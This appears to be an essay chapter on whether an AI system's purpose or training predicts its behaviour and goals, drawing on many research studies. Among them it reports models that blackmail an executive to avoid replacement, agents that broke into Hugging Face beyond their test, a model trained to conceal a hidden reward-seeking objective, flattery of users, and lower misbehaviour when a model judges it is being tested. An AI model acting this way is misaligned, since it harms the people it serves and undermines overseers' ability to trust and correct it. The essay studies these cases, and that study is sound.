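An average can hide how much copies of a model differ. If 70 copies in 100 always use the correct rule and the other 30 never do, the average accuracy is 70 per cent, although no copy has that accuracy. The average is also 70 per cent if every copy is right 70 per cent of the time, and in both groups we would give an untested copy a 70 per cent chance of being right. But in the first group we can predict from a single test sentence how a copy will answer the next one, while in the second the test is almost no help. Differences between trained models are therefore less of an obstacle for someone who can test the model she will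 use, provided that she tests it in the right kind of situation.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for ways to predict which copies would do well. They trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The networks' final pretraining errors were within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

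The typical network was 89 per cent accurate on new examples of this kind. When the examples mixed cities from both groups, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pretraining error poorly predicted which networks would do best, as the 27 with the lowest error included only 2 of the 15 best performers. A simple analysis of how each network represented the cities internally, made before fine-tuning, was a better predictor, with 7 of the 15 in the top tenth of its ranking.

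Yang and Park also tried transferring the ability from a good network to two poor ones. Training the poor networks to copy the good network's internal representations raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27 and 28 per cent, while training them to imitate its outputs left them at about 7 per cent. The setting is small and artificial, although the researchers achieved a similar transfer in two small language models. The experiment illustrates well the view that individuals carry out mechanisms, since networks that had the same purpose and behaved almost identically on familiar examples differed in their internal organisation, and that difference mattered later.

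Seeds can also affect whether training makes a model misbehave. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports experiments that repeated this fine-tuning with two seeds on a range of open models. Three models became worse on average with both seeds, but for each of them the deterioration was statistically significant with only one seed. In one case, the weaker result only just missed the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest models, became clearly worse with both seeds.

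### Five models with one specification

The chatbots that companies release usually differ in size and training data as well as in random seed, but several may share a purpose in the sense that their developers intend them to do the same thing. OpenAI, for example, publishes a specification of how its models should behave.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave 12 models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one request, the user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would save 50 per cent. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

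Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests, after thinning out similar ones, on which five OpenAI models disagreed sharply, although OpenAI had trained all five to follow the same specification. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the specification. Some of its principles conflict, as when a model should assume that the user has good intentions but also avoid helping someone cause harm. Other principles are open to more than one reading. The specification also sometimes allows very different answers. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways of staying safe, but the AI models checking the answers judged that all the answers complied with the specification.

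The checkers found that all five models had complied in 76.1 per cent of a random sample of all the requests, but in 17.9 per cent of a sample of requests that the OpenAI models answered differently from one another. The checkers agreed only moderately about what the specification required.

Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so their results don't show how often these models would disagree in ordinary use. Some of the disagreement may also come from variation between runs of the same model. But the study identifies a cause of variation that was absent from the BERT experiment. When developers have not decided which of two values should come first, we can't predict from their intentions which one a particular model will favour. Knowing the developer still helped somewhat, because Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's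 Gemini models gave more weight to emotional depth.

### Many runs of one model

Even runs of a single model can give different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much this matters when a model makes mistakes. They split the error into two parts, as in the dung fly example:

error = bias² + variance

Here bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10 and we ask each of three models four times.

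| Answers in four runs | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but someone who had seen the first model's mistakes could predict its next answer exactly. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the calculation that works with probabilities.

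The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this. But even on the same question, longer runs were less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

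In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy.

A model isn't necessarily harder to predict when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 15 to 6 and variance from 5 to 4. The share due to variance rises from 25 to 40 per cent, but the larger model is more accurate and its runs differ less. Someone trying to predict the next run should care about the amount of variance rather than its share.

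Averaging 32 independent answers reduces the variance to 1/32 of a single answer's but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance fell in this way when they combined o4-mini's answers. A model's average behavior is therefore much easier to predict than its behavior in a single run. However, averaging can't undo harm that a single run has already done, such as deleting a customer's files.

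Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They expect these failures to resemble industrial accidents. However, they chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted. Where the two differ, they worry that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

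Their conclusion also depends on what we count as an outcome. A chess program that chooses at random among several strong moves will play a different game each time but may win them all, in which case its moves vary a great deal even though its results don't. A chatbot whose goal is to please could likewise give a customer different false answers in different runs. Inconsistent answers are some evidence against a stable goal, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the goal would have required the same answer each time.

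Runs can also agree when we might expect them to differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes experiments in which language models wrote programs from instructions that allowed more than one interpretation. For between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the unclear tasks in one set, all ten programs did the same thing. However, the models often missed the intended interpretation. Ten matching programs are therefore good evidence of what an eleventh will do, but much weaker evidence that the model has understood what the user wanted.

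### When individuals agree

Those who think purpose predicts behaviour can reasonably reply that members of a kind vary mostly where selection or training was weak, or where the situation is unfamiliar, and that predictions based on purpose were never meant for those cases.

The BERT copies' scores on the familiar test support this, as do later studies of pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that small language models of five sizes, pretrained in 50 runs, developed in highly consistent ways, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined some of the same models word by word. Copies with different seeds came to give common words fairly similar probabilities. For rare words, their predictions ended up less alike than before training, when every copy gave all words roughly the same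 probability. Late in training, copies of the larger models grew more alike, but copies of the smallest did not.

Zhao and colleagues also found that more relevant training can make copies more alike. They randomly reset the top of a small language model in 80 different ways, then retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups, one of which scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required form. When questions made up more than a fifth, all 80 copies scored about as well as guessing or better. For a model three times as large, a tenth was enough to achieve this.

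This agreement has limits even in fairly familiar situations. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that on one standard test, accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), earlier work found that models of the same size may reliably solve a task or fail it entirely, depending on the seed. Larger models are more likely to succeed, but the result for a particular model is still uncertain. In the experiment on forming questions, some copies learned the wrong rule even when every sentence meant to favour one rule favoured the correct one.

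The reply is still broadly right that strong training and familiar situations make individuals more alike. But individuals can behave alike without serving their purpose. The copies of BERT agreed about passive sentences because they had all learned the same shortcut. Male Australian beetles similarly courted beer bottles, and anyone who had watched a few could have predicted what the next male would do without knowing what courtship is for.

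## What an AI system's purpose tells us about its goals

People usually ask what an AI system wants because they hope to predict more than its past behaviour alone would allow. A system with a goal may find new ways of pursuing it, so knowing the goal would help predict what the system will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. What developers trained the system to do is the obvious evidence of its goal, though even an ordinary chatbot's history supports several purposes at once.

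OpenAI's GPT-4o answered questions in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. Its formal objective was to predict text during pretraining and to earn reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also intended it to follow the company's published specification, the Model Spec, and to be useful to the user.

Suppose one user asks GPT-4o why her bread hasn't risen. Another, clearly hoping for praise, shows it his plan to put his life savings into a business that will almost certainly fail.

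| Purpose | Reply about the bread | Reply about the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (formal objective of pretraining) | A common cause, such as old yeast | Whatever people usually write in reply, which could be kind or scathing |
| Earning reward (formal objective of reinforcement learning) | The same | Whatever the scoring favours, which is praise if users' approval counts for a lot |
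| Following the specification (developer's intention) | The same | Honest criticism, because the specification tells the model not to flatter people |
| Serving the user (developer's intention) | The same | Praise if this means giving him what he wants now, or a warning if it means protecting his interests |

OpenAI inadvertently tested these predictions in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

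The specification prohibited flattery both before and after the update, so anyone who relied on the specification would have missed the change. Someone who knew how the reward had changed could have predicted more flattery. But that prediction would have been just as accurate if GPT-4o had merely learned to praise people, without having reward as a goal. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed for one of these purposes to be the system's own goal.

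### Training that gives a system goals

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the same is true of many trained networks, and that only some kinds of training also give a system goals.

His example of a network without goals is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compared its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network accordingly. AlexNet's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so the network could not learn to give one answer in order to do better on later pictures.

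Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Each of DQN's moves affects what it sees next, and a move that earns no points may be necessary for earning points later. DQN learns the value of such moves by repeatedly correcting its own estimates. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After the move, it receives a reward R and finds itself in a new situation s′, where the best action seems to be a′. The error in its original estimate is

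R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a door and none for picking up the key. Let γ be 0.9, start all the estimates at zero, and let the program correct each one by half the error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. If it then has to choose between the key and a coin worth one point, it will choose the key. With enough practice, its estimate for the key will approach 9.

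The program now picks up the key because of what this makes possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. In his view, a system is an agent with goals only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to the later effects of its actions.

On this view, pretraining doesn't give a language model goals. When someone uses the model, each word it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. But during pretraining, the next word always comes from the human text, whatever the model predicted, so the model has no opportunity to learn to choose one word to make a later one easier to predict.

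Butlin's test is harder to apply to a chatbot after reinforcement learning. Each word affects the words that follow, and the reward depends on the whole answer, so the model can learn to choose early words that lead to a high-scoring answer. But if we treat the whole answer as a single action, and developers score each answer separately, no action affects the next question. The chatbot then resembles a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin says such programs are not generally agents. Newer models raise less doubt, because developers also train them on long tasks in which the model runs a program, reads the result and decides what to do next.

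Butlin's account is awkward for forecasters because it can distinguish between systems that behave identically. He discusses a trained game-playing program and a second network trained to copy the first program's recorded move in every situation. The two may play identically, but Butlin says that only the first is an agent, since the second never learned from the consequences of its moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, when it released small models that it had trained to imitate the answers of its reasoning model R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own. On Butlin's account, R1 could have goals that these models lack, but where they behave in the same way, we would make the same predictions for both.

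Butlin's account also ties a system's goals to whatever earned it reward, whether or not it now acts accordingly. The networks trained on CoinRun earned reward by reaching the coin, so they failed by this standard when they ran past it. The standard lets us judge how well a system has performed, but it may be a poor guide to how the system will behave. Butlin says he doesn't mean to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

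### Which purpose counts

Even if training can give a system a goal, we still have to decide which of the system's purposes is that goal. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider a related question about meaning. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a bank's customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. They ask what makes this output a judgement that she is a high risk, and suggest that the answer may depend partly on what the program is for.

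They say a program's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the program (much as a wasp's behaviour serves the wasp's survival), or from the combined system of the program and its users. They suggest choosing whichever would give the people interpreting the program the most knowledge, but they don't choose one themselves.

These options can give GPT-4o different purposes. OpenAI intended it to follow the specification. However, it survived partly because people liked it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. If we treat GPT-4o and the man with the business plan as one system, that system's purpose might be to make a good decision about his savings. By criticising his plan, the model could both follow the specification and help him decide well, but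 flattering him might do more for its survival.

Cappelen and Dever's rule is to choose the purpose that makes a program's outputs most informative. This makes sense if we want to learn about Lucie from her score, but it is less suitable for predicting the program's behaviour, because a different purpose might predict its outputs better.

They also explain why we can't infer a system's goal just from the rule used to score it. In their story, a programmer trains a network to spot loans that borrowers won't repay. He then realises that some mistakes cost more than others, and starts scoring the network by how much money its mistakes lose. A network that wrongly refuses 20 sound borrowers, losing £500 in interest on each, makes more mistakes than one that wrongly approves a single bad loan of £50,000, but it loses the bank £40,000 less. Finally, he scores the network by the bank's overall financial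 health. Profits rise, but he no longer knows what in a loan application the network bases its decisions on.

Cappelen and Dever argue against saying that the network is looking for loans that will improve the bank's finances. They compare it to a human adviser whom the bank has asked to devise rules for approving loans. If he said that he looks for applications that will improve the bank's finances, we would think he was holding something back. He must be looking for some other property, and he looks for it in order to improve the bank's finances.

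This is a convincing argument against inferring goals from rewards. The thumbs-up ratings can explain why training made GPT-4o flatter people without explaining what in a conversation set off the flattery. The argument is less convincing if it assumes that the trigger must be a single property. Unlike the adviser, who may have a rule he can state, the network may combine thousands of small influences that don't amount to any rule we could put into words. Cappelen and Dever say that the programmer would have to examine thousands of the network's recommendations just to test one guess about what it favours.

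### Working back from behaviour

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address this question directly in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). Interpretationism starts from behaviour instead of training history. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), it holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, desires depend on the overall pattern of behaviour, and no particular part of the system needs to correspond to each one. Interpretationists can therefore attribute desires to very simple creatures without supposing that those creatures are conscious.

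The main argument for this approach is that we understand one another the same way. If someone crosses the road whenever she sees a dog, we conclude that she wants to avoid dogs, without examining her brain or asking how she became that way. The approach also makes a goal useful for prediction, since a desire that didn't fit the system's behaviour would explain it poorly.

An interpretationist can rule out some of GPT-4o's purposes as its main goal. If GPT-4o had mainly wanted to continue text as people do, it would have had little reason to describe itself as an AI or to refuse requests that human writers often fulfill. A desire to help people within certain rules explains both behaviors. After the April update, a desire for approval explained more of what it did. So an interpretationist could say the update changed what GPT-4o wanted, even though OpenAI's intentions for it had stayed the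 same.

The approach becomes harder to apply once we allow for beliefs. If a chatbot tells a customer that a dangerous heater is safe, it may want to please her and know that the answer is false, or it may want to tell the truth and be mistaken about the heater. We need some view of what it believes to work out what it wants, and vice versa. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, recommends Goldstein and Lederman's account and describes a related idea, on which we expect a system to believe what it ought to, given its purposes, information and capabilities. That would help us work out what the system believes without first settling what it wants, but only if we already know its purposes.

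Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to put a number on how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. A policy π is a complete account of what the system does in each situation. One version of their measure is

G(π) = P(π | reward chosen at random) / P(π | policy chosen at random)

The numerator of G is the chance of getting a policy by picking a reward rule at random and then picking a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that rule. The denominator is the chance of getting the same policy by picking from all policies at random. Some of the paper's experiments used artificial worlds with ten situations and four possible actions in each, so there were 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible policies. If the first method produced a certain policy once in every 10,000 tries, G would be about 105 for that policy. In these worlds, policies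 that scored as more goal-directed were less likely to stay where they were.

We can't tell which goal the system has from a high value of G, and we can only roughly estimate G in a large language model. Xu and Rivera described their results, including some from a language model, as preliminary.

A language model's behaviour may also be too unsteady to count as pursuing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act, and they found inconclusive evidence that language models have such dispositions. An interpretationist also has to decide how much behaviour can vary between runs and still reflect a stable desire. Most models in 2024 only answered questions, but systems that spend hours on a task provide much more behaviour to interpret.

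### A goal that researchers planted

Researchers can test these methods on a system whose goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever gets high scores from reward models, which imitate human raters. Developers would not normally want their model to have this objective.

The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and first trained the model on documents saying that reward models have them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing.

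The model also exploited the other five, although no training had rewarded it for this. A list of the reinforced behaviours would have given no reason to expect this, but someone who knew the objective could have predicted it with the help of the documents, which were needed to show what the model had learned about reward models. If the documents also gave the impression that AI assistants usually behave this way, imitation could explain part of the result.

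The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, discovered the objective. They also found ways to make the model reveal more than it was supposed to. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover the objective. Because only one team was restricted in this way, we can't tell how much the restriction contributed to its failure, or whether access to the internal workings or the data would have helped it more.

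This experiment is the best evidence so far that a goal can predict behaviour that a language model's training didn't reinforce. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a goal, because the researchers worked hard to create this one.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. No one had planted a goal for investigators to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

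METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the program that scored the test worked, rather than the more obvious one of stealing the answers.

Of the purposes that a chat model's history supports, earning reward comes closest to predicting that OpenAI's agents would attack a company outside the test, since finding out how a task is scored often helps to earn a high score. OpenAI did not intend the attack, so anyone who expected the agents to follow their instructions, or to serve the people running the test, would have predicted that they would not attack. The purpose of predicting text gave little reason to expect either outcome.

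But METR's conclusion doesn't show that the agents wanted reward. Developers don't normally adjust a model's parameters during a test, so a high score would not have reinforced the behavior that produced it. The agents may have cared about scores wherever they found them, or they may have learned a narrower habit of checking how a task is scored because this helped them complete tasks in training. In either case, individual agents would have been carrying out a mechanism where it no longer had the effect that once made it successful.

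The two explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that cares about its score should stop inspecting the scorer if it learns that nobody will record the result, while an agent that inspects scorers out of habit might carry on.

Even the purpose of earning reward would have helped us little in predicting what a single agent would do. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, although their developer had presumably trained all the agents for much the same things. To predict which agents would join, we would need to know what each had encountered during the test, and perhaps how chance had affected its first few steps.

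### What to add to purpose

The behavioral selection model suggests how a forecaster might use what she knows about training to estimate how likely each motive is. She then needs other evidence to tell them apart.

A researcher can observe a system in situations where different possible motives would lead to different behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 language models in charge of the email of invented companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, though nobody had asked them to.

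A single scenario like this leaves several explanations open. A model might be acting to avoid replacement, or it might be continuing the story as a thriller writer would, since the emails contained both a threat and a secret. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real or a test before it acted. It used blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it was only finishing a story, because the story was the same in both cases. It also means that a model may look safer in tests than it is.

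The training data can reveal motives that a model has not had a chance to show, as it did for the teams investigating the planted objective. But reading the data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any lists that broke a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

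Someone reading the lists would have seen only numbers. To predict the new preference, she would have needed to know which model wrote them and what its instructions were. The effect generally did not occur when the two models started from different parameters. So a forecaster needs to know where the training data came from as well as what it contains.

Measuring a model's internal activity can help tell apart two motives that lead to the same answers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recorded activity inside the language model Llama 3.3 70B while it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. From these recordings they built a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether the model is being deceptive. They then tested it in other situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. When they set the probe to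 raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it detected between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

How far we should trust a deception probe's alarms depends on how common deception is. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that detects 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones will catch about 95 deceptive answers and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

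Even if an alarm correctly detected deception, we still wouldn't know why the model was being deceptive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal measurements can't identify a system's beliefs, desires or intentions on their own, and that we should begin by analysing its behaviour. One condition it discusses for counting an internal state as a belief is that the state should help produce the system's behaviour. The same condition seems to apply to goals. If a probe detected deception whenever a chatbot said that a dangerous heater was safe, we would have reason to think that the chatbot was lying. To conclude that it was lying to please the customer, we would also need to know whether it stopped lying when a customer seeking a refund hoped to hear that the heater was dangerous.
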